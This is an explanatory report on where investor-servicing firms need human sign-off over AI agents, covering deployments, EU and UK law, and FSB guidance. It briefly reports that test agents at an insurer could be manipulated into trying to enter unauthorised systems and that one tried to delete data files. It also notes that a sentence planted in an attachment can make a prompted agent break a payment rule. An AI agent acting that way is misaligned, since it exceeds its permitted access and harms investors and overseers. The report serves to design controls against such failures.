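# Enforcing the line between automated processing and human decisions in investor servicing

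## What investor servicing involves and where AI has entered it

Investor servicing is the administrative work of admitting people and institutions as investors in a fund, keeping the register of who owns what, carrying out investors' orders and payments, and answering their questions. Funds commonly hire a specialist firm, called a transfer agent, to do this work. The New York bank BNY says it services 7.61 million investor accounts. *The Next Generation of Transfer Agency*, BNY's white paper for fund managers, treats the register as the core of the transfer agent's role and the other tasks as services built around it.

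Computers have done part of this work for decades, wherever the input arrived in a fixed format, but clerks had to handle letters, scanned forms and emails. AI agents can now read these documents and prepare the resulting payment or register entry. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. A firm that uses agents has to settle which decisions they may make on their own, and then prevent them from making any others.

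### Who does what

The fund is a legal vehicle, usually a company, a partnership or a trust, that owns the investments and often has no employees. Its manager chooses what to buy and sell. An administrator keeps the fund's accounts and calculates the net asset value, which sets the price at which investors enter and leave. The transfer agent deals with the investors. ZEDRA's *Fund Transfer Agency & Investor Services*, one provider's description of the job, places the transfer agent between the manager and the investors. One firm may be both administrator and transfer agent, since each job uses information from the other. An investor who calls the manager's helpline may be speaking to the transfer agent's staff without knowing it.

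US law still defines transfer agents by older tasks, such as countersigning new securities and registering transfers. Transfer agents have since taken on dividend payments, mutual fund redemptions and AI-enabled services, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Modernization of Transfer Agent Rules* (2026). The existing rules assume paper certificates and manual processing, but many transfer agents now operate as software providers, according to National Law Review's *A New Regulatory Framework for Transfer Agents* (2026). The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, proposed an overhaul of the rules on 1 September 2026.

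AI brings in two more parties. The vendor supplies the AI system or the workflow software it runs in, and the vendor usually relies on a model provider, the company that trained the language model. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) gives an example from money-laundering investigations, where Amalgamated Bank works with an agent developed with FIS, a financial software company, that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. In fund administration, TMF Group has chosen the AI company DwellFi as a partner, according to the two firms' announcement on EIN Presswire, *TMF Group selects DwellFi as strategic AI partner*. Investors in the funds that TMF services have probably never heard of DwellFi.

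The chain can also be shorter, or split in a different place. BNY built its own AI platform, Eliza, which runs partly on Microsoft's cloud and can work with different models. The Paypers' *Broadridge deploys Agentic AI across capital markets* describes two ways that Broadridge, a large supplier of processing services to banks and brokers, offers its agents. A client can install the platform in its own systems and keep operational control, or hand the whole operation, including staffing, to Broadridge. In the second arrangement, the people who supervise the agent work for the company that sells it, so it is harder for the client to know what the supervision involves, but the client still has to answer to its investors for the result.

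### The life of an investment

Apex Group's *Transfer agency services* lists services that roughly follow the stages of an investment's life: onboarding and screening investors, then handling subscriptions, redemptions, distributions and investors' queries. Each stage includes some processing, where the right answer follows from the data and a rule, and some work that requires a person's judgment.

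Investor servicing starts with identity checks. Software can read a passport, copy the name and date of birth into a file and compare them with sanctions lists. A person has to decide whether a near match is the same person, and whether an applicant's account of where the money came from is believable. Processing a subscription, the purchase of units in the fund, is mostly calculation. The money received is divided by the price, the units are allotted and the register is updated. It needs judgement when the money comes from an unknown third party's account or the name on the form differs from the name on the transfer.

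Changing an investor's bank details alters only a few fields and moves no money, but it determines where every later payment goes. The only hard part is establishing that the request came from the investor. A perfectly completed form is weak evidence of that, because a fraudster can complete one too, so staff typically call the investor on a number already on file.

In a redemption, the investor sells units back to the fund and the transfer agent pays out the proceeds. For most funds on most days, calculating the payment only requires multiplying the number of units by their price. Funds that hold assets which are slow to sell may limit how much they pay out at once. Fund professionals call this limit a gate, a term unrelated to the software gates that engineers put in front of payment systems. According to BNY, the transfer agent then has to scale down each request, explain the result and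 handle the extra calls. If investors ask for €10 million and the fund will pay €6 million, each receives 60% of their request, which a spreadsheet can calculate. Whether to impose the limit, and at what level, is a decision about fairness between investors who leave and those who stay.

Distributions, the fund's regular payments of income, are the most mechanical stage, apart from exceptions such as a returned payment or an investor who has died. Complaints are the least mechanical. Software can log and acknowledge them, but a person must decide whether the firm was at fault and what it owes. Even recognising a complaint takes some judgment, because an investor who politely asks for the third time where the money is may never call it a complaint.

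So a firm can't draw its line by automating some stages and leaving others to staff. Sorting by job is also too coarse for controlling payments, because one clerk's role contains hundreds of harmless steps and a few that can lose an investor's savings. Peter Torrente, who leads KPMG's US banking practice, says in El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026) that his firm helps banks review all their roles and determine which belong to agents, which to people and which to both. That may be a sensible way to plan staffing.

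In a hypothetical case, an individual investor asks to redeem €180,000 two days after somebody changed the bank account on the investor's record. The firm requires two approvals for any payment above €100,000. Redemptions and account changes are both ordinary, but together they fit a familiar fraud, in which a thief who has got into an investor's email redirects the payments and then asks for the money. They fit just as well with an honest customer opening a new account to receive the proceeds. Calculating the payment and counting the approvals take no judgment, but deciding whether the investor made the change does. The two-approval rule applies to this request only because of its size. A request for €90,000 would raise the same doubt but fall below the threshold.

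### Two old habits and three ways of drawing a line

Long before they had AI, financial firms used a rule called maker-checker for risky instructions, under which the person who prepares an instruction may not approve it. One employee enters the payment, and another compares it with the investor's request and releases it. The rule catches typing errors and stops a dishonest clerk from making a fraudulent payment alone.

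Straight-through processing, by contrast, takes a transaction from order to settlement without anyone re-entering or releasing it, and providers advertise the lack of manual work. MUFG Investor Services' *Transfer agency specialists supporting investor servicing for alternative investment funds* promises that investors' data will move from transfer agency to payment engines and bank accounts with "no manual touch points". Most firms need straight-through processing for routine items and manual handling for the rest. Even straight-through processing depends on a human decision, because whoever wrote the rule decided in advance that payments of a certain kind could go through.

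Machine learning at first fitted easily into maker-checker. BNY Mellon (now BNY) described a platform that extracted the amount, beneficiary and account from clients' payment requests. The platform generated the message that moved the money only after the client had reviewed and authenticated the result and the bank had given final approval. The software was the maker, and people at two institutions were the checkers. An AI agent can also be the maker. It produces an instruction, meaning a structured and not yet authorised proposal to change something. Problems arise when the agent can also carry out the instruction, or when a second agent does the checking. Two agents built on one model satisfy the wording of the rule, but they may well misread the same document in the same way, in which case the second approval adds very little.

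The transfer agent in the invented case could write a policy saying that its AI agent must never release the €180,000 by itself. Standard Chartered, for example, states on its *Artificial intelligence* page that human judgment remains fundamental, particularly in risk management, regulatory compliance and client outcomes. Such a text binds employees and gives managers and auditors a standard to measure conduct against, but it has no effect on what software can do.

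It could also put the rule that payments above €100,000 need two approvals into the agent's prompt, the text the model receives with each task. The agent will probably comply nearly every time. But the model receives the rule as text, like everything else it reads, including the investor's email, and all of that text affects its output. A misread amount, a very long case file, a sentence planted in an attachment or a new version of the model can lead the agent to break the rule. If the agent has a working login to the payment system, nothing else prevents the payment from going to the bank.

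The remaining option is to put the check in separate software. The payment system accepts instructions only from a program that counts the approvals itself, and the agent has no other way to move the money. No payment goes out without two recorded approvals, regardless of how, or whether, the model understood the rule.

A firm has good reasons to use all three together. Someone has to write down the rule before anyone can program it, and a well-prompted agent wastes less of the approvers' time. But only the separate check prevents the payment. That check can count two approvals, but it can't detect whether either approver looked at the bank account.

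### AI in the work in 2026

Public accounts of AI in this industry nearly always mention a human reviewer, but they rarely make clear which of the three kinds of line keeps the reviewer involved.

BNY has published more than most firms about its AI agents, which it calls "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) put their number at over 100 in October 2025. In The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*, a BNY Pershing executive gave the number as 160 in March 2026, but PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reported roughly 140 a month later. Perhaps the bank counts them in more than one way. Readers can learn little from any of these counts about what the agents are allowed to do.

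Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a case study from May 2026, describes two of them more usefully. One repairs addresses on cross-border payments. It reads the address, calls a mapping service to find out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. The other answers clients who ask about their payments. It assesses how urgent the email is, pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a manager. Neither works specifically on fund redemptions, but a transfer agent handles both tasks every day.

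According to the case study, payment checks that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These figures come from BNY and from Microsoft, which sells the bank cloud services and AI tools, and no error rate accompanies them. When reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's work, the agent's team concluded that the work was not wrong and that the reviewers were clinging to old habits. The team responded with coaching and retraining. That could be good management of a new tool, or it could be the start of teaching reviewers to object less. The published account doesn't include enough information to tell which.

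Each digital employee at BNY has its own login and a human supervisor. The bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, described one of them, "Payment Pete", this way in remarks reported by El Economista. A separate login helps with control because a bank can let the agent prepare payments but not release them. Whether BNY does this is not public. The bank also puts every new agent through sixteen steps of review boards and risk evaluations. That process covers only the agent's approval before it starts work, so a firm still needs a way to approve individual payments.

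Standard Chartered, a London-based bank with a large business in Asia, began by using language models to turn clients' PDF instructions into trade inputs. The bank's head of product for securities services said in The Asian Banker's *Standard Chartered prioritises tokenisation, AI and the future of securities services* (2025) that this was live in markets where clients send many PDFs. The bank has also published a design for client service. In *Agentic AI in Asset servicing*, Song (2026) describes how a client service manager would pass a question about a failed trade to an "AI operator", a coordinating agent that splits the job among specialised agents. These agents would retrieve the trade, interpret the reason for the failure, predict which related trades are at risk, and draft an answer. The manager would then review and refine the draft before it goes to the client. Song offers this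 as an illustration and reports no results.

Juniper Square, which sells software to private investment funds and also administers them, uses its AI agent Fay to check financial statements and investors' account statements before they go out. Juniper Square (2026) says that AI reads the documents and extracts the figures, while ordinary code does every calculation, so the same inputs always give the same answer. This division of labour is sound, but if the AI misreads a figure, the code will calculate with the wrong number. Fay also compares figures across several reports, which should catch some of these errors. The company claims that Fay runs more than 150 checks and cuts review time by about 80%. It saves this time by showing reviewers only the exceptions, so the system also decides which items no person reviews.

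Other suppliers are moving into the servicing tasks themselves. The Paypers reports that Broadridge has agents in production for workflows including account opening and maintenance and customer inquiries, and the company says humans supervise all of them. Fund Recs, an Irish firm, sells agents that each do one job and inherit the permissions of the user they act for, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Fund Recs launches Fund Recs AI Ops*. Inherited permissions stop a junior clerk's agent from using a senior manager's powers, but they don't enforce maker-checker, because an agent acting for someone who can approve payments would inherit that right unless the platform blocks it separately.

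It is hard to say how far this use of AI has spread. A June 2026 KPMG survey, cited by El Economista, found that 51% of banks were testing AI agents, but testing an agent doesn't mean using it in production. In the spring, The Paypers described large-scale production use among financial institutions as still limited. Some of the most striking numbers are forecasts. For instance, FIS and Amalgamated Bank project that their agent will cut the time for a money-laundering investigation by about 98%.

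The industry has begun to argue about whether to remove the human reviewer. WatersTechnology's *OnCorps eyes AI-driven fund administration* reports that many see the "human in the loop" as a stage on the way to agents that finish the job alone in specific cases. Song writes that execution should be "autonomous by default", with people stepping in for sign-offs and difficult issues, and expects some workflows to come close to full autonomy. Five months later, Alvaro Garrido, the same bank's chief operating officer for technology and operations, sounded more reserved. In FutureCIO's *StanChart COO* (2026), he said that the bank was running pilots, that he saw no case of "agents operating on their own", and that he wanted a control framework around the agent so that the bank always knows how it reached a decision. The two positions overlap, since Song keeps people for sign-offs and Garrido is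 happy for agents to help execute every process, but neither settles which points require a person to sign off.

There is a reasonable case for removing the reviewer, because a person who approves drafts all day without changing any adds little except delay. Straight-through processing, which has long let ordinary code complete transactions, is a precedent for this, but a limited one. That code handles inputs in a fixed format, under rules that somebody could write out and test beforehand. An agent is valuable because it can handle inputs for which nobody wrote a rule, such as an email explaining why a bank account changed.

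## Which decisions the law and supervisors reserve for a person

No law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a person to approve every payment or register entry that an AI agent prepares. The binding rules reserve a much smaller set of decisions for people, mostly about whether a firm accepts, refuses or keeps a customer. They therefore protect investors from automated refusal far better than they protect money from theft. Supervisors have published guidance that covers payments and directly addresses AI agents, but firms may depart from it. This distinction matters when designing a boundary because a firm can relax its own limits if they prove too strict, but not the legal ones.

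### Automated decisions about individuals in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This obligation falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For investors' data, that may be the fund, its manager, the transfer agent or several of them jointly. Because only individuals have the right, a pension fund that subscribes does not have it, but the directors whose passports it submits do.

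A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the investor, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the investor explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the investor obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A person may therefore intervene only after the decision, and only if the investor asks. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as the biometric data used in a face match at onboarding. An automatic refusal based on that match needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

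In the hypothetical case of the €180,000 redemption, Article 22 would do little to stop an agent from releasing the money, because the investor apparently asked for the payment and performing the contract would normally justify automating it. An automatic freeze is easier to challenge under Article 22. An honest investor who needs the €180,000 to complete a house purchase has a good argument that the freeze affects them significantly, and if nobody at the firm reviews it, the decision is solely automated. A hold that a clerk reviews the same morning is probably just a step towards a decision.

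Adding a person doesn't always take a firm outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. They must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and they must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

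In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

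The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, it would owe the applicant an explanation that it couldn't give, and SCHUFA, which could give one, would owe nothing. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if no customer complains.

Vendors of onboarding software could be in SCHUFA's position. Suppose a vendor's model rates each applicant's money-laundering risk from 0 to 100, and the transfer agent's staff refuse nearly everyone above 80. The vendor may then be making the decision under Article 22, even though a clerk enters the refusal. It is unclear how strongly staff must rely on a score before this happens, because the Court named no percentage. The judgment also concerned two separate companies, so a transfer agent that runs the model itself faces the older question of whether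 its reviewers do enough for the decision to count as human. In both cases, the firm will want to know how often its staff depart from the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. The customer's safeguards would remain, so the change would help firms that want to automate decisions but still have someone available to reconsider them.

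### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. British firms may now make most significant decisions automatically without needing to qualify for an exception. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

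The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not, so a firm that builds its software around the current interpretation of the phrase should expect to revise the software.

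Two remaining restrictions matter for investor servicing. A firm still needs a specific justification to automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics. It also can't make a solely automated significant decision if its legal ground for processing the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a new ground that covers crime prevention among other purposes. A British fund platform might well choose that ground for its fraud checks, because it wouldn't have to weigh its own interests against the customer's, as it usually would. If it does, a person has to be meaningfully involved before the platform refuses or freezes anything significant.

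A transfer agent with investors in both Dublin and London could run two processes or apply the stricter rule to everyone. A single process is easier to test, and automating only the British refusals would probably save little.

### Accepting and refusing customers

The clearest rule reserving decisions for people is in the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, 2024/1624. From 10 July 2027, it applies to "obliged entities", which include banks, investment funds and fund managers. Article 76(5) lets them make decisions through automated processes and AI systems under certain conditions. The system may use only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who a customer is and where the money comes from. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. Some decisions also need "meaningful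 human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.

Those decisions are:

- to enter into a business relationship with a customer, to refuse one, or to maintain one
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside any continuing relationship
- to increase or decrease the due diligence that the firm applies to a customer

This goes beyond the GDPR in several ways. A person must take part in acceptances as well as refusals, whether or not the customer asks, and the customer's consent doesn't remove the requirement. The provision refers to customers, who may be companies, but it is in an article on personal data, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't apply to a purely corporate file. That argument would rarely help, because corporate files nearly always contain the names of directors and owners.

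Firms are most likely to overlook the item on due diligence. Many onboarding systems recalculate customers' risk ratings overnight, and these ratings determine how much each customer is checked. If an AI system moves an investor from high to medium risk and the firm stops asking for proof of the source of funds as a result, the system has decreased the due diligence. From July 2027, a person must be involved in that change, even if no money moves and the investor doesn't notice.

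No court has yet interpreted "meaningful human intervention" in this regulation. The phrase may allow one compliance officer to approve a list of 200 low-risk applicants together, or it may require separate attention to each. The regulation also doesn't state when the intervention must happen, but intervention meant to ensure that an acceptance is accurate does little good once the customer's money is in the fund.

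The regulation also generally forbids obliged entities to outsource the decision to accept a customer, so the person who makes it usually has to work for the entity itself. There is an exception for certain funds that delegate the processing of subscriptions. Many funds that use a transfer agent should qualify, but they have to check that they do.

A firm already needs senior management's approval before it starts or continues a business relationship with a politically exposed person, or with a family member or known close associate of one. Politically exposed persons are people with prominent public functions, such as ministers, members of parliament and senior judges. EU countries have the approval rule in their national laws, and the new regulation will apply it directly from July 2027. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 contain it too.

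Under EU law, senior management can include an employee below board level who knows the firm's money-laundering risks well enough and is senior enough to take decisions that affect them. Software therefore can't just count approvals, since two signatures from junior clerks don't satisfy the rule. It must record who counts as senior management and seek their approval when an existing investor becomes a minister. An AI agent can check whether an investor holds public office, assemble the file and draft the request for approval.

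The law also makes a designated officer responsible for reporting suspected money laundering. In the EU, the firm's compliance officer must send the report to the authorities. In the UK, a nominated officer must consider each internal report and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. An agent may flag the €180,000 redemption, but it can't perform either officer's role.

### How much of the work the AI Act covers

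Deloitte Luxembourg has claimed that most AI in asset servicing is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III. That list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

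Annex III covers private finance in two entries under essential services. One covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Annex III has no entry for keeping a fund's register, calculating a redemption, changing a bank account or checking a private firm's customers for money laundering, so Deloitte's claim looks wrong for ordinary investor servicing.

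Some investor-servicing systems are on the Act's list or close to it. Some private funds collect investors' money in instalments, and an AI system that judges whether an individual can pay future instalments comes close to assessing creditworthiness. Software that infers callers' emotions from their voices is listed under biometrics. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so software that only compares a selfie with a passport for that purpose isn't on the list.

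The employment entry could surprise a firm more, since it includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. An AI tool that grades the employees who approve redemptions falls under the high-risk rules, even though the agent that prepares €10 million of those redemptions a day may not.

Where the rules apply, Article 14 requires the provider of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

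Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Only certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics need confirmation by two people. For other systems, an employee who watches the results and can intervene in time may be enough. A firm that advertises its sign-offs as compliance with Article 14 may therefore be doing more than the article requires by having a person approve each output, but it would fall short if its staff had no way to stop the system.

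The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review reported that month, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance on agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard setters, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. The guidance contains twelve practices, four for the organisation as a whole and eight for managing AI systems throughout their life cycle. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and exposure.

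The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), was meant for all types of financial institution. Its tenth practice is for firms to match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The final version keeps these criteria, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Under the draft, the people involved in oversight also need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

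The draft describes several forms of oversight. Under "human-in-the-loop", a person approves everything the AI decides, which suits work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving health insurance claims. Under "human-on-the-loop", people intervene periodically or when necessary, for instance when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated. Under "human-in-command", which the FSB intended for highly autonomous systems such as agents, people decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits. The draft adds kill switches, which halt or restrict a system, and ways for customers to contest a result. A transfer agent could reasonably combine all of these, with approval for a changed bank account, periodic checks on routine replies to investors, and a switch that stops the AI agent altogether.

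The draft is more specific about payments than any of the laws. For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggests restricting the agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a transaction has to go through a person before it is executed, and keeping a record of each agent's transactions. The €100,000 threshold in the hypothetical case follows this pattern, though the FSB named no amount.

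The draft recommends defining in advance which actions an agent may never take and which need approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope. It also recommends giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires ("least privilege"). Staff who didn't design a system should monitor it, and the firm should investigate when reviewers approve everything without changes. If the firm buys the system from a vendor, it should find out whether the design allows effective oversight and what oversight the vendor provides when it updates the model.

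In October the FSB strengthened the part on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight is "critical" in higher-risk uses, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The draft had already suggested approval at "appropriate checkpoints", but which checkpoints are appropriate is a matter of opinion. A trigger such as "the bank account changed less than 30 days ago" is easier to test because software can evaluate it. News reports on the final version don't mention the draft's wording on dual authorisation or restricted access to payment systems, so a firm should check that the final text includes either measure before citing it.

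The FSB also dropped its comparison of AI agents to "synthetic employees", which it had made in June when it suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents. In the final guidance, the FSB instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also warns that what an agent does and can do may change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

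Firms such as BNY can keep calling their agents "digital employees", and separate logins and human supervisors remain good controls. The problem is assuming that agents resemble employees in other ways. A manager who has watched a clerk handle redemptions correctly for five years has good reason to trust them with larger ones. The same record is weaker evidence about an agent, because the vendor may have replaced the model overnight. Clerks also tend to notice when an instruction makes no sense, and they worry about their jobs. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems during testing, and one agent tried to delete data files.

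Voluntary guidance can indirectly put pressure on firms to comply. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a briefing on the June draft by the law firm Skadden, describes the practices as likely to influence supervisors. Skadden earns fees from advising on compliance, but the prediction is plausible. After a fraudulent payment, a supervisor is likely to ask why the agent could release it without approval. A firm that could say only that the guidance was voluntary would have a weak answer.

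### Securities regulators and the case against detailed rules

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, released an AI toolkit in May 2026. IOSCO cannot bind the firms its members supervise, so the toolkit can affect a transfer agent only if a national regulator adopts it.

FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers in the United States, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority their users intended and take a series of steps that is hard to audit. The report suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. It creates no new obligations and is addressed to FINRA's member firms. A company that distributes a fund's shares in the United States is usually a member. A transfer agent that isn't also a broker-dealer is overseen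 by the SEC or a banking regulator instead.

The FSB also stopped short of detailed rules, calling the practices in its June draft a menu and disclaiming any intention to impose a prescriptive approach. In response, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the effort to promote a consistent and coordinated approach across countries and pointed to the potential benefits of AI agents. Large financial firms have an obvious interest in avoiding detailed rules, but there are also good reasons to avoid them in investor servicing. A legal threshold of €100,000 would be trivial for an insurance company's redemption and far too high for a retired teacher's savings. Thieves could also evade it by requesting slightly less. Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. The "synthetic employees" recommendation lasted four months, and if it had been law, firms would have spent those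 months rewriting staff policies to comply.

A firm can satisfy a broad principle on paper with almost anything. "Appropriate human oversight" might describe a careful call to the investor or a clerk who approves 400 payments in a morning, and a supervisor will struggle to prove which one the firm meant. A small transfer agent may prefer a strict rule, since it can't easily use a principle to persuade a large vendor to change a product. Article 76(5) offers a better model than either extreme. It names the decisions that need a person precisely enough for a programmer to list them, and lets each firm work out how that person should reach a view.

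No such article covers most servicing decisions. EU fund law, for example, leaves the decision to limit redemptions to the fund's manager or the fund itself, but doesn't regulate how far they may rely on software in making it. The table lists the main decisions alongside the relevant law and guidance. It uses the FSB's June draft where the October changes don't affect the point.

| Decision | Binding law | Non-binding guidance |
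|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse an investor | EU: meaningful human intervention from 10 July 2027. EU and UK data protection law already covers significant automated decisions about individuals | FSB: human approval when risk-based triggers apply |
| Accept or keep a politically exposed person | EU and UK: senior management approval, already in force | FSB: more intensive oversight for higher-risk uses |
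| Increase or decrease due diligence on an investor | EU: meaningful human intervention from 10 July 2027 | FSB: oversight matched to risk |
| Report suspected money laundering | EU: compliance officer responsible for the report. UK: nominated officer determines whether there are grounds for suspicion | None specific to this decision |
| Pay a redemption | No general requirement for a person to approve it | FSB draft: human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and restricted access to payment systems |
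| Freeze or refuse an individual's redemption | EU: GDPR Article 22 if solely automated and significant. UK: Articles 22A to 22D on the same condition | FSB draft: a way for the customer to contest the result |
| Change an investor's bank details | No general requirement for a person to approve it | FSB: human approval when risk-based triggers apply |
| Limit redemptions across a fund | EU: the manager or the fund decides, with no specific rule on the use of AI | FSB: more intensive oversight for higher-risk uses |
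| Reject an individual's complaint | EU and UK data protection law if solely automated and significant | FSB draft: a way for the customer to contest the result |

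## Sorting decisions and setting the thresholds for sign-off

The law reserves only a few servicing decisions for people, so a firm has to sort the rest itself. It can do this in a decision register, which lists every decision in a process, who or what may make it, and under which conditions. The firm enters the decisions reserved by law first, because it can't weigh those requirements against other considerations. It sets the remaining entries according to how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone would notice in time to repair it.

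### Breaking the work into decisions

A decision point is a step with at least two possible outcomes, where the difference matters to an investor, the fund or the firm. "Process a redemption" contains too many decisions to be one entry. In the hypothetical €180,000 case, the agent has to recognise the email as a redemption request, identify the investor, read the amount, work out which day's price applies and choose the bank account. Then a person or a system has to release the money. Only this last step moves money, but a mistake in any earlier step can make the payment wrong.

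Filing an email as a general enquiry or closing an alert is easier to overlook than a step that changes the investor's record, but it needs an entry too because it may end the matter. One way to find such steps is to review some closed cases, including a few that went wrong, and ask what would have happened if each step had gone the other way.

The firm then asks five questions about each decision:

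- Can the firm undo it, and until when?
- How much money could the investor, the fund or the firm lose?
- Does the rule leave discretion, or do the facts settle the answer?
- How does the decision affect the investor, for example by refusing them or blocking their money?
- How soon would an error show?

Singapore's framework for AI agents, from the government agency IMDA, cites high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of steps that need human approval. Few steps in fund servicing are strictly irreversible. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a transfer agent can cancel units it allotted to the wrong investor, but both get harder within days. An entry should therefore give a deadline, such as the hour at which the day's payments go to the bank.

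It is easy to underrate how long an error can take to show. If an agent allots 1,000 units instead of 100, the next comparison with the fund's cash will probably reveal it. But if the agent overlooks a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor special terms, the figures may still be consistent. Ocorian's *Who checks the machine?* (2026) describes several errors of this kind, including a missed cut in the management fee. Ocorian is a fund administrator and sells the checking it recommends, but it is right that comparing figures can't reveal a document the AI never took into account.

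A task's importance to the business is a poor guide to the harm it can do. As the FSB pointed out in its June draft, an agent with a minor task may still have access to sensitive data. The draft also distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. A decision register should start from inherent risk. Otherwise a firm might rate a decision as low-risk because a clerk checks it, and later remove the check because the rating is low.

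When a firm scores each answer from 1 to 5, letting the worst score decide is safer than taking the average. A change of bank details has only one bad answer, the possible loss of every later payment, and the average would hide it. Using the worst score sends too much work to people at first, but the firm can usually fix that by splitting the decision. For example, most incoming payments match a subscription in name, amount and reference, so only the others need a person.

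### Four outcomes and ten decisions

Unless the rules forbid the action altogether, an entry ends in one of four outcomes:

- **AI alone:** the AI's output takes effect, and nobody looks at it unless a problem appears.
- **AI alone with later sampling:** the output takes effect, and staff check a random selection afterwards.
- **AI proposes, a person signs:** nothing happens until an authorised person approves the exact instruction.
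- **Person only:** the AI may collect documents but may not recommend an answer.

Sampling suits errors that the firm can still correct when it finds them, but a small sample will probably miss rare errors. If 0.2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 18% chance of including a wrong one. The firm would need to check about 1,500 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The table shows how a transfer agent for an EU fund with individual investors might fill in its decision register. Another firm could defend different answers.

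| Decision | Can the firm undo it? | Possible loss and effect on the investor | Discretion | When an error shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a subscription form | Yes, until it allots units | Small in itself, but later steps use the data | None | Within a day, if later checks compare the fields | AI alone with later sampling |
| Match a payment whose name, amount and reference all agree | Yes, for a few days | Usually a short delay | None | At the next reconciliation | AI alone |
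| Match a payment from an unknown third party | Partly | Up to the whole payment, and possible money laundering | Some | Perhaps never | AI proposes, a person signs |
| Clear a name that resembles a sanctioned one | Not after money has moved | Fines for the firm, while a false match locks out an honest investor | Some | Perhaps never | AI proposes, a person signs |
| Accept an unusual source of wealth | With difficulty | Fines for the firm, or a wrongful refusal for the applicant | Wide | After years, if at all | Person only |
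| Change bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment | Little, but the facts are uncertain | When a payment fails to reach the investor | AI proposes, a person signs after calling the investor |
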